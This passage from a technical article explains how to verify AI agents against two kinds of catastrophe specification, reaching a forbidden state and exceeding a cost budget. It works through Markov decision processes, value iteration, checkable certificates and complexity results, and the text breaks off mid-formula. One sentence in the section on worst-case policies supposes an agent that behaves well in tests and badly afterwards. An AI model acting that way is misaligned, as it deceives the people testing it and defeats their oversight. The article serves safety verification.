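# Two formal definitions of catastrophe for AI agents: reaching a bad state and exceeding a budget of accumulated cost

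## The model, the two definitions and the complexity classes

A safety specification defines what an AI agent must not do, precisely enough that an engineer can check it against a model of the agent and its surroundings. An agent here is a program that repeatedly takes an action, observes the result and chooses the next action. Specifications define catastrophe in two main ways. Either the agent enters a forbidden state, or the total harm or cost of all its actions exceeds a set limit.

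A company that uses an agent to maintain its servers might give it two rules, "never leak the credentials" (the passwords and keys it works with) and "never cause more than 100,000 dollars of damage in total". One step is enough to break the first rule, while the second can be broken by a series of steps that don't look alarming individually, such as ten outages that each cause 11,000 dollars of damage. Because the same command may work one day and fail the next, "never" has to be replaced by a probability. The company wants to know how likely the agent is to break each rule, and whether that likelihood is below a chosen threshold, such as one in a million.

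### Chains, decision processes and policies

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random with fixed probabilities. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, write it as a triple $(S, s_0, \delta)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\delta$ gives each state $s$ a probability distribution $\delta(s)$ over the next state. A run is an infinite sequence $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ in which every move has positive probability. The probability that a run begins with $s_0 s_1 \ldots s_k$ is the product of the probabilities of the moves between those states. The next move depends only on the present state, so the state must include anything about the past that matters.

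A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. In each state $s$ the agent picks an available action $a$, and $\delta(s,a)$ is the probability distribution of the next state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, also called a scheduler or strategy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy broadly, as a function from the whole path so far to a probability distribution over actions. A language model that chooses each command after reading the transcript of its earlier ones has a policy of this kind. The simplest policies assign one fixed action to each state, regardless of the path that led there.

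Once the policy is fixed, no choice remains and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. If the policy depends only on the current state, the chain has the same states as the MDP. If it also depends on the past, the chain's states are the possible histories, of which there are infinitely many.

A small invented example makes this concrete. The maintenance agent is in one of three states: working, done or leaked. While it is working it can take a quick step or a careful one, with these results:

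| Action | Job done | Still working | Credentials leaked | Damage on the step (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 40 |
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 10 |

If the agent always takes the quick step, the probability that its run begins "working, working, leaked" is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on the numbers in such a table. Suilen and colleagues call the assumption that the transition probabilities are precisely known "often prohibitive in practice", and survey models that replace each probability with a range and assume the worst value in it. Nobody has exact figures for an agent acting on the internet. Both kinds of specification need them, so this weakness gives no reason to prefer one definition of catastrophe to the other.

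### The two quantities

Let $F$ be the set of bad states, defined as catastrophic in the specification. The reachability probability, written Pr(reach $F$), is the probability that a run ever enters a state in $F$. For the credentials rule, $F$ contains only the state "leaked". An agent that always takes the quick step leaks the credentials with probability 0.01/0.98, about 1 per cent. An agent that always takes the careful step leaks them with probability 0.001/0.501, about 0.2 per cent.

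For the damage rule, each step $i$ of a run carries a non-negative whole-number cost $c_i$, and the accumulated cost is the sum

$$K = c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + \cdots$$

The budget is a number $B$, and the cost tail is Pr($K > B$), the probability that the total cost $K$ exceeds the budget. Haase and Kiefer keep $K$ finite by assuming that every policy eventually reaches a final state with probability one and that no cost accrues after that. The maintenance agent meets this condition because each step has a fair chance of ending the job.

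The budget $B$ is 100, with costs in thousands of dollars. An agent that always takes the quick step exceeds the budget if it needs at least three steps, which has probability 0.02², or 0.0004. An agent that always takes the careful step exceeds it only if it needs at least eleven steps, but it has to repeat the step far more often, so the probability is 0.499¹⁰, or about 0.00096. The careful policy is therefore more dangerous under the damage rule, although it is safer under the credentials rule.

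### One policy or all of them

A verifier (whoever checks the agent against the specification) can ask two questions about the same model. The first is how likely the agent is to break the rule when its policy is fixed and known. The second is how large that probability can be over every policy $\sigma$ the MDP allows, written $\max_\sigma \Pr_\sigma(\ldots)$.

The maximum is the right figure for an agent whose behaviour the verifier does not trust. Nobody can write down a large neural network's policy in a form that predicts all its choices, and a model that had learned to work against a rule might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. If the maximum is below the threshold, the agent's actual policy does not matter for that rule, provided that the MDP includes every action the agent can take. A maximum above the threshold shows only that some policy is dangerous, perhaps one that no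 sensible agent would follow.

Under the credentials rule, the worst policy takes the quick step every time and leaks credentials with probability 1 per cent. Under the damage rule, the worst policy takes careful steps until the damage reaches 70 thousand dollars, then takes a quick step that raises the damage to 110 thousand. An agent following this policy exceeds the budget whenever it is still working after seven careful steps, which happens with probability 0.499⁷, or about 0.0077. That is eight times the probability for an agent that is always careful. The agent has to track the running total to do this much harm, so Haase and Kiefer's definition lets a policy depend on the cost so far.

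Haase and Kiefer state their problem as a yes-or-no question: is there a policy under which the total cost $K$ meets a given condition with probability at least $\tau$? A planner would use the condition $K \le B$ to check whether some policy keeps to the budget with that probability, and a verifier would use $K > B$ to check whether some policy exceeds it. Haase and Kiefer note that binary search over $\tau$ gives the highest achievable probability to within $2^{-i}$ after $i$ answers, so twenty answers give it to about one part in a million.

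### What running time is measured against

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length $n$ is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The length is the number of symbols needed to write the input down, so it depends on how numbers are written.

Binary encoding uses the digits 0 and 1, so a number $B$ takes about $\log_2 B$ digits. Unary encoding uses one tally mark for each unit. Thirteen is `1101` in binary and `|||||||||||||` in unary. The budget of 100,000 dollars takes 17 binary digits or 100,000 tally marks. Counted in cents, it takes 24 digits or 10 million marks.

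An algorithm that takes one step for every unit of the budget runs in linear time if the budget is written in unary, but in exponential time if it is written in binary, because each extra binary digit doubles the work. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but can be exponential in the number of their digits. Haase and Kiefer measure running time against binary input, both for costs and for the numerators and denominators of the probabilities. People write budgets in decimal, which is similarly compact, so a limit of a billion dollars takes only six more digits than a limit of a thousand. Unary is a fair measure when the costs are small counts, such as one point for each incident.

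The way the states are described also matters. An explicit model lists every state and transition, so its length grows with their number. A program or a set of variables can describe the same system far more briefly. For example, fifty yes-or-no variables allow $2^{50}$ states, about a million billion. An algorithm that is fast relative to the length of the explicit list may be impractically slow relative to the length of the short description.

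### The classes, from P to EXP

Complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and theorists treat a problem as tractable if it is in P.

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A proposed list is quick to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

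PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class closest to the verifier's question. A problem is in PP if there is a program that tosses coins, always stops within polynomial time, and accepts on at least half of its random runs exactly when the answer is "yes". With $m$ coin tosses there are $2^m$ equally likely runs, and the answer may depend on a single one of them, so running the program a few thousand times and counting how often it accepts is not enough to determine the answer.

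PP contains NP because a program can guess a proof at random, accept if it is valid, and otherwise accept with probability slightly below one half. If no valid proof exists, the program accepts less than half the time. A single valid proof raises the acceptance probability above one half, provided the gap below one half is small enough.

*Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) defines the counting hierarchy, CH, in levels. The bottom level is P, and each higher level contains the problems a PP program can decide if it can look up, in one step, the answer to any instance of a fixed problem from the level below. Replacing PP with NP in this definition gives the polynomial hierarchy. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm that can look up answers to PP problems in this way can decide every problem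 in the polynomial hierarchy.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. EXP allows time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length. It contains PSPACE because a program with $m$ bits of memory can pass through only about $2^m$ configurations before it repeats one. Together:

$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PP} \subseteq \mathrm{CH} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP}$$

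Theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, but the proof does not show which. The other separations are conjectures. Haase and colleagues report that most complexity theorists expect CH to be smaller than PSPACE. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, said he was 96 per cent confident that P and NP differ. Fortnow also believes they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

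The closest anyone has come to proving that counting problems take more than polynomial time is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November 2026. It means that no polynomial-size circuit built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that is as hard to compute as any count of the solutions to an NP problem. A polynomial-time algorithm that works on the digits of the entries could still exist, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that whether such counts take more than polynomial time remains unknown. P and PP might therefore be equal, though few people expect it.

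### What hardness means in practice

A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem can be proved PP-hard without any unproved assumption, but concluding that it has no polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming that P and PP differ.

Even then, the conclusion is only that any algorithm that is right on every input must be slow on some of them as inputs grow. It doesn't establish which inputs those are or how large they have to be, and it doesn't cover approximate answers. Individual cases can still be easy, as with the maintenance agent, whose cost tail took two lines of arithmetic to calculate. Fortnow makes the general point about NP that even if P and NP differ, some solvers can work well on the instances people care about, and that if they are equal, the algorithm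 that proves it may be too slow to use.

An extreme case came in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT (deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true) needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI's algorithm is faster in the limit, but Szeider showed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result also brought nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. Among the famous NP problems, Subset Sum is the close relative of accumulated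 cost.

If the conjectures hold, no polynomial-time checker for the damage rule can return the exact verdict on every model with costs written in binary. But for the credentials rule, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the largest probability of reaching a bad state over all policies, given an explicit model. For the damage rule, Haase and Kiefer proved that comparing the cost tail with a threshold is PP-hard even when the policy is fixed and no state can recur before the run ends. They also proved that the problem is EXP-complete when the policy can be chosen and the condition on the total may combine several limits. P and EXP are known to differ, so that version has no polynomial-time algorithm even if the conjectures are false. Adding the running total to the state turns the damage rule into a rule about bad states, but the enlarged model can grow with the budget, which may be exponential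 in its number of digits.

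## Computing the probability of reaching a bad state

A verifier can compute the probability of reaching a bad state from each state by relating it to the probabilities for the states one step later, then solving the resulting equations. It doesn't need to follow any run to its end.

### One equation for each state

Consider a maintenance agent with a fixed policy and four states: work, unsafe, done and leaked. In "unsafe", the credentials sit in a log file that outsiders could read, but nobody has read them yet, so only "leaked" is a bad state. The agent moves as follows:

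| From | To done | To work | To unsafe | To leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

Let $x_s$ be the probability that a run starting in state $s$ ever enters "leaked". Then $x_{leaked}$ is 1, and $x_{done}$ is 0 because the run is over. Each of the other two values is an average over the next step:

$$x_{work} = 0.89\,x_{work} + 0.01\,x_{unsafe}$$
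$$x_{unsafe} = 0.80\,x_{work} + 0.20$$

The first equation gives $x_{unsafe} = 11\,x_{work}$. Substituting this into the second gives $10.2\,x_{work} = 0.2$, so $x_{work}$ is 1/51, about 2 per cent, and $x_{unsafe}$ is 11/51, about 22 per cent. As a check, the agent takes 9.8 steps from "work" on average, and each has a 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 chance of leading straight to a leak. Multiplying 9.8 by 0.002 again gives 1/51.

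Any Markov chain with a finite list of states works the same way:

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in F \\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } F \\ \sum_t \delta(s)(t)\, x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $n$ states there are $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, which standard Gaussian elimination solves in about $n^3$ arithmetic operations. Without the middle line, the equation for "done" would be $x_{done} = x_{done}$, which any number satisfies. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that setting every value to 1 would then solve the system for any model. A graph search can find the zero states without using the probabilities.

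### The worst policy as a linear program

Now suppose that in "work" the agent can take either the usual step or a shortcut, which finishes the job with probability 0.50, continues with 0.47 and enters "unsafe" with 0.03. On any one step, the shortcut is three times as likely as the usual step to expose the credentials, but an agent that always takes it leaks them with a probability of only 1.2 per cent, because the job ends sooner. A verifier therefore can't find the worst policy by picking the action that looks riskiest in each state. Trying every policy is also impractical, because two actions in each of 100 states already allow $2^{100}$ policies, even if the agent ignores the past.

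A linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints, avoids the comparison:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to}$$
$$x_s = 1 \text{ for } s \in F, \qquad x_s \ge 0 \text{ for all } s,$$
$$x_s \ge \sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\, x_t \text{ for every } s \notin F \text{ and every action } a \text{ available in } s.$$

For this agent the inequalities that matter are

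$$x_{work} \ge 0.89\,x_{work} + 0.01\,x_{unsafe} \quad \text{(usual step)}$$
$$x_{work} \ge 0.47\,x_{work} + 0.03\,x_{unsafe} \quad \text{(shortcut)}$$
$$x_{unsafe} \ge 0.80\,x_{work} + 0.20$$

and the smallest values that satisfy them are 1/51 and 11/51, as before. The worst policy takes the usual step every time. The program has one unknown per state and one inequality per available action in each state, and general algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time even when the input is in binary. That is the whole argument for the polynomial bound, which Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, state for the largest and the smallest reachability probability alike.

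Minimising gives the maximum probabilities because every solution $z$ of the inequalities is an upper bound on them. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The probability of reaching $F$ within zero steps is 1 for a state in $F$ and 0 elsewhere, so $z$ is at least that large. Suppose that, from every state, $z$ is at least the greatest probability of reaching $F$ within $n$ steps. Whatever action the agent takes next, the inequality for that action makes $z_s$ at least the average of $z$ over the next states, and so at least the probability of reaching $F$ within $n+1$ steps. The bound therefore holds for every number of steps, and hence for the probability of ever reaching $F$. The maximum probabilities themselves satisfy the inequalities, so they are the least solution. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) prove the same fact in matrix form in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses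 for probabilistic reachability constraints*.

Larger solutions appear if the agent can stall. Suppose it has a third action in "work", waiting, which always leaves it there. The inequality for waiting is $x_{work} \ge x_{work}$, which rules nothing out. If the verifier instead required each value to equal the largest average over the actions, every number from 1/51 to 1 would now be acceptable for $x_{work}$. A value such as 0.7 would satisfy this requirement only because waiting in "work" leads back to "work", and the agent's actual runs would not reach the bad state with that probability.

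### Why no record of the past is needed

The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so $z$ bounds the probability of a leak even if the agent consults its whole transcript, chooses at random or keeps a count.

A much simpler policy reaches the bound. In each state, it takes an action whose inequality holds with equality at the least solution. If several actions qualify, it takes one that begins a shortest route to $F$ through such actions. This tie-break rules out waiting forever, which satisfies its inequality with equality but never leaks anything. The least solution also solves the equations for this fixed policy. Those equations have only one solution, so the values are the policy's leak probabilities. Choosing randomly between two actions would not raise the probability, since an average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers. Giro (2012) adds in *Efficient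 computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* that a single policy of this kind is the worst from every starting state.

This is because two runs that reach the same state have the same possible futures, and the credentials rule depends only on what happens up to the first leak. If the agent has been in "unsafe" five times without a leak, the sixth visit is as dangerous as the first. But under the damage rule, earlier damage brings the agent closer to the limit, so the worst policy there had to track the running total.

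*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verification tool Storm, extracts the best policy for reaching a state as a table with one action per state. It notes that a policy for reaching the state within a bound on cost needs memory. A deadline on reaching a bad state also requires memory, since the worst action may depend on the time left.

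### Value iteration and when to stop it

Tools rarely solve the linear program. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, report that linear programming often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. The leading tools, PRISM and Storm, use variants of value iteration by default.

Value iteration starts with 1 for every bad state and 0 for every other state. In each round it replaces the value of every state outside $F$ with the largest average next-state value that any available action gives. After $n$ rounds, the value of a state is the largest probability of reaching $F$ within $n$ steps. For "work" the first four rounds give 0, 0.006, 0.0088 and 0.0103, and the values continue to rise towards 0.0196. The shortcut gives the larger average in rounds two to four, and the usual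 step gives the larger average from round five on.

Stopping when the values barely change can give an answer that is far too low. Suppose the agent has no shortcut and is nearly always idle: at each step from "work" it finishes with probability $10^{-7}$, enters "unsafe" with probability $10^{-8}$ and otherwise stays. It is still ten times as likely to finish as to enter "unsafe", so the probability of a leak is still 1/51. Suppose also that the computation stops once a round changes no value by more than one in a million. The first round raises the value of "unsafe" to 0.2. The second raises the value of "work" to $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and changes nothing else, so the computation stops there, with a leak probability about ten million times too low. Applying the same tolerance to relative change gives a better answer, but the computation still stops too early, after roughly a million rounds,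 at about a tenth of the true value.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) explains that either rule can give an arbitrarily wrong result, whatever the tolerance. Because the values approach the true probability from below, the error makes an agent look safer than it is. According to Brázdil and colleagues, the popular tools had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem affects practical benchmarks as well as contrived cases.

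Interval iteration fixes this by adding a second set of values, which starts at 1 except in states that cannot reach $F$, and falls as the first set rises. The true probability always lies between the two, so the tool can stop when the gap is small enough. Waiting would prevent the gap from closing, because it keeps the upper value of "work" at 1 forever. Tools avoid this by merging each end component, a part of the model where the agent can choose to stay forever, into a single state before they start. *Sound Value Iteration* instead calculates the probability that a run could still reach $F$ after $k$ steps, and uses it to limit how much the value can still rise.

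Interval iteration has a sound stopping rule, but it can be slow. On the idle agent, it needs more than 100 million rounds to narrow the gap to one in a million. Each further zero in the two small probabilities adds one digit to the input and multiplies the number of rounds by ten, so the running time is exponential in the length of the input. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the popular algorithms generally need exponential time in the worst case, yet most entrants in tool competitions rely on value iteration rather than the method with the polynomial guarantee.

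Exact methods can also be fast. Giro starts an exact linear-programming solver from the policy found by an approximate run. If that policy is optimal, the solver only has to confirm it, and in Giro's experiments this took less time than the value iteration before it. For the idle agent, such a method solves two equations and returns 1/51.

### Certificates that a third party can check

If a company sends its regulator the figure of 2 per cent and the name of the tool that produced it, the regulator has to trust the tool. Chatterjee and colleagues list programming errors, unsound algorithms, rounding and faults in outside libraries as reasons for doubt. Even a published sound algorithm can contain a mistake. Kohlen and colleagues mention an omission in the pseudocode of one such algorithm, and the omission shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models.

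The inequalities of the linear program offer a way round this, because any set of values that satisfies them is an upper bound. The company can send the values, and the regulator can substitute them. To certify that the agent leaks with probability at most 2 per cent, $x_{work} = 0.02$ and $x_{unsafe} = 0.216$ will do:

- Usual step: 0.89 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.01996, which is at most 0.02.
- Shortcut: 0.47 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.216 = 0.01588, which is at most 0.02.
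- From "unsafe": 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.216, which is at most 0.216.

It doesn't matter how the company found the numbers. A false claim of 1 per cent could not pass, because it would need $x_{unsafe}$ to be at least 0.208, and the usual step would then give 0.01098, which is more than 0.01.

Proving a lower bound on the maximum probability takes more than proving an upper bound, because inflated values look consistent when the agent can wait. Chatterjee and colleagues give each state an additional number that bounds its distance from $F$, which shows that the agent can reach it. A safety rule needs only the upper bound.

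They built certificates into Storm and tested them with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per run. An exact method and their best variant of interval iteration together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. A separate checker, which the team proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, usually finished within 30 seconds on models of up to about a million states. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because rounding to the nearest number can make a value slightly violate its inequality. Rounding upper values up and lower values down removed many of these failures.

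Kohlen and colleagues proved the solver itself correct, from the mathematics down to low-level code. They ran it on 49 benchmark instances with between 1 million and 100 million states. None reached the 10-minute limit, and the proved solver was about as fast as the unproved ones. Those times include the iteration but not the work of building the list of states.

Model size remains the practical obstacle. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) divides a model into blocks and concentrates on those where the values vary most. On models of up to a million states, this method was at most twice as fast as PRISM. Certificates and solvers proved correct do not check the step that turns the engineer's description into a list of states, and they cannot show that the description fits the real agent.

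### Models described by variables

Engineers seldom list the states by hand. They usually write a short program with variables, which the tool expands into an explicit list in memory, as Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) describe in *UMB*, a proposal for a common file format. This list can be large. The running example of Volk and colleagues, a children's board game with a die, a raven and four trees bearing four fruits each, has 22,469 states. A fifth tree would multiply that number by roughly five.

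The polynomial bound is in terms of the number of states listed. When the input is instead a short program that describes the states, finding the largest reachability probability is EXP-complete in the length of the program. Exponential time is enough because $n$ yes-or-no variables give at most $2^n$ states, which a computer can list before solving the linear program.

The proof that no algorithm is much faster uses two-player games. Every problem in EXP can be reduced to deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game whose positions have short descriptions and whose length is limited by a move counter. The agent makes the first player's moves, and coin tosses determine the second player's. If the first player can force a win, the agent can reach a winning position with probability 1. Otherwise, whatever strategy the agent uses, some sequence of tosses with positive probability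 prevents it from winning, so the largest probability is below 1. A polynomial-time algorithm for the largest reachability probability would therefore decide every problem in EXP in polynomial time. Since P and EXP differ, no such algorithm exists.

Fixing the policy lowers the complexity class only to PSPACE. An ordinary program with a small memory is a Markov chain whose transitions all have probability 1, and deciding whether it ever enters a given state is PSPACE-complete. Random transitions do not raise the class, because an algorithm can solve the linear equations piece by piece without storing them all at once.

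On compact models, the credentials rule no longer has an advantage, because its worst case is in the same complexity class as the hardest version of the damage rule. Many real models are easier than the worst case because their states follow a pattern. Storm can store the board game's 22,469 states as a diagram with 88 nodes, and merging states that behave alike shrinks the game by 95 per cent. Brázdil and colleagues build only the parts of a model that can still affect the answer, which for some models is a small fraction of the whole.

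### Agents that see only part of the state

So far the agent could tell which state it was in. A real maintenance agent may not know that a log file contains credentials, and then it can't distinguish "work" from "unsafe". A partially observable MDP models this by giving each state an observation and letting the agent's policy depend only on past observations and actions. Memory becomes useful again, because the agent can use this history to help infer the hidden state.

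Volk and colleagues report that verifying such models is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. The problem becomes decidable if the verifier limits the agent's memory in advance. Junges and colleagues connect that version to the existential theory of the reals, the problem of whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The existential theory of the reals is NP-hard and lies within PSPACE.

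A safety check can still use the largest probability for the fully observed model as an upper bound, because an agent that sees everything can do whatever a partly blind one can. The linear program computes this bound. In an example from Volk and colleagues, another player secretly removes fruit before the board game starts, and the best chance of winning is 0.660 for players who cannot see what is missing and 0.666 for players who can. The verifier faces the undecidable problem only if the upper bound is above the threshold and it needs a tighter one.

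### What this means for a language-model agent

The largest models in the experiments above had about $10^8$ states. A language model's transcript of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take $10^{5000}$ forms, each a separate state. Nobody can list that many states, so a polynomial-time algorithm that needs the list can't be used.

Part of this difficulty disappears when the verifier considers all policies. The transcript is the agent's memory, and the worst policy needs no memory, so the model can leave out the transcript unless the agent's surroundings react to it. The model can also leave out the neural network. It must still describe the files, accounts and servers that the agent acts on and the people who answer its messages, which is far too much to list in full.

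The easy bound for agents that see only part of the state can also be far too high here. If the state includes a password, a policy that sees the whole state can type it in, so the calculated probability of a break-in is close to 1. An actual agent would first have to find the password. The verifier can add a variable for "has read the password file" and allow the login only when it is true, but somebody has to think of every such variable.

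Brázdil and colleagues also use samples to compute statistical bounds on the largest reachability probability for systems that a verifier can run but not describe. Their method stores values for each pair of state and action, so it depends on returning to the same states many times, which cannot happen when the state is a growing transcript. Estimating the risk of one fixed agent by simulation is simpler.

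A more workable model describes only the agent's permissions. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has opened a particular file, holds a particular account or can send data out, give about a million states. Current tools can solve a model of that size and certify the result. The bound then holds for any language model with those permissions, provided that the list of actions is complete and no action is riskier in reality than in the permissions model.

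## Computing the probability that total cost exceeds a budget

The probability of exceeding a budget depends on both the current state and the cost accumulated so far, so one probability for each state is no longer enough. The difficulty of the calculation depends on whether the model has loops and whether the agent can choose its actions.

### Four purchases

Suppose an agent orders four spare parts that cost $3,000, $5,000, $6,000 and $7,000. Each part is in stock with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the agent pays only for parts in stock. The agent has no choices to make, so the process is a Markov chain. It has five states, one for each number of orders placed so far, and never returns to a state it has left.

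There are 16 equally likely sets of parts, and their totals are 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21. Eight of these are at most 10, so the agent stays within a budget of 10 with probability 8/16, or 1/2. Two exceed 17, so the cost tail for a budget of 17 is 2/16, or 12.5 per cent.

Each probability is a count of subsets divided by 16. With 60 parts there would be $2^{60}$ subsets, about a billion billion, which is too many to list. If the parts cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every total from 0 up to the sum of all the prices occurs exactly once, so $B+1$ subsets fit within a budget of $B$. If the prices are small whole numbers, many subsets share a total, and a program can track totals instead of subsets. Neither shortcut works when the prices have many digits and are irregular.

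### Why counting subsets is PP-hard

The Kth largest subset problem is to decide whether at least $N$ subsets of a given list of numbers have a sum of at most $B$. The K in the name refers to the count $N$, not the accumulated cost, and the problem concerns subsets with small sums despite its name. Any instance can be turned into a question about a purchasing agent that orders one part for each of the $m$ numbers, where each part is in stock with probability 1/2. The agent keeps to the budget with probability at least $N/2^m$ exactly when at least $N$ subsets have a sum of at most $B$. For the four parts, at least 8 subsets total at most 10 exactly when Pr($K \le 10$) is at least 8/16.

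An algorithm that compares the probability of exceeding the budget with a threshold therefore also solves the subset problem. Haase and Kiefer proved that the subset problem is PP-hard in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* (2015). Their proof starts from the PP-complete problem of deciding whether more than half of all true-or-false assignments make a logical formula true.

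The first step translates the formula into a list of numbers and a target $T$, so that the number of subsets with sum exactly $T$ equals the number of assignments that make the formula true. The formula "x or y" is true for three of its four assignments. Five numbers and the target 112 can represent it:

| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 101 | x is true |
| 100 | x is false |
| 11 | y is true |
| 10 | y is false |
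| 1 | filler |

To sum to 112, a subset must contain exactly one of the two numbers for x, which gives the 1 in the hundreds place, and exactly one of the two for y, which gives the 1 in the tens place. The units digit must be 2, and the filler adds only 1, so at least one variable must be true. The only three subsets that work are 101 + 11, 101 + 10 + 1, and 100 + 11 + 1. An agent that orders parts at these five prices spends exactly 112 with probability 3/32.

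The translation needs an exact total, but a budget only sets an upper limit, so the second step subtracts two counts. The number of subsets with sum exactly $T$ is the number with sum at most $T$ minus the number with sum at most $T-1$. For the four parts, 8 subsets total at most 10 and 7 total at most 9, so one subset (3 and 7) totals exactly 10. A budget checker returns only yes or no, but binary search over $N$ finds each count in about $m$ calls. A polynomial-time checker would therefore make it possible to decide the majority question, and with it every problem in PP, in polynomial time.

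The result holds even when the policy is fixed, the model has no loops, every probability is 1/2, and the condition is the single inequality $K \le B$. Researchers previously knew only that such problems were NP-hard. Haase and Kiefer show that the same argument applies to the practical problem of computing how likely a message is to cross a series of computer network links within a time limit when each link adds an independent random delay.

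The proof relies on very long numbers. The translation uses one digit for each variable and each clause, so a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses produces prices with 250 digits, far more than real prices have. If the prices had to be written in unary, the translation would take exponential time and the proof would fail.

The loop-free problem is also in PP. A program can toss coins to simulate a run, add up the costs, and accept if the total is within the budget. It stops quickly because no state recurs. PP requires a threshold of one half, so if the specification demands a probability of 0.9, the program first rejects with probability 4/9 and otherwise simulates a run. If the agent stays within the budget with probability exactly 0.9, the program then accepts with probability 5/9 × 0.9 = 1/2. The problem is therefore PP-complete.

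### Loops and very long probabilities

Most agents can repeat a step, so a simulated run may last too long for a polynomial-time program. The exact probability can also be too long to write down. Suppose an agent pays one dollar for each attempt at a job, and each attempt fails with probability 1/2. It spends more than $B$ dollars only if its first $B$ attempts fail, which has probability $2^{-B}$. For a budget of a million dollars, writing out this probability takes a million binary digits. Comparing it with one in a thousand is easy, but in a model with several loops the verifier may have to compare two numbers of this length that are almost equal.

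Complexity theorists study such comparisons through a problem called PosSLP. A straight-line program is a list of instructions, each of which adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results, starting from 0 and 1. The problem is to decide whether the last result is positive. Thirty instructions can produce a number with more than 500 million binary digits, by computing 1 + 1 and then squaring repeatedly, 29 times in all.

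Haase and Kiefer proved that an algorithm for checking budget conditions on models with loops could also solve PosSLP. They first rewrite the PosSLP program without subtraction, so the question becomes whether one result, $a$, is at least as large as another, $b$. They build a block of states for each instruction. In an addition block, a run goes through one of two earlier blocks, so the numbers of possible routes add. In a multiplication block, it goes through both in turn, so the numbers multiply. Squaring sends the run through the same block twice, which creates a loop.

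Because blocks are shared, a run can leave a block by the wrong exit. Wrong exits can be detected from the total cost, as with the digits in the "x or y" example. Each transition has its own digits in the total, and the total equals a particular number only if the run has used every transition the right number of times. That total has probability $a/D$ in the chain for $a$ and $b/D$ in the chain for $b$, where $D$ is the same known number in both.

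A fair coin joins the two chains. After heads, the agent pays a very large sum and enters the chain for $a$. After tails, it pays nothing extra and enters the chain for $b$, so the final total almost always reveals which way the coin fell. The budget condition accepts a run if the coin came up heads and the total is exactly right, or if it came up tails and the total is anything except the right one. Apart from an error too small to affect the answer, the probability of acceptance is

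$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{a}{D}+\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{b}{D}\right),$$

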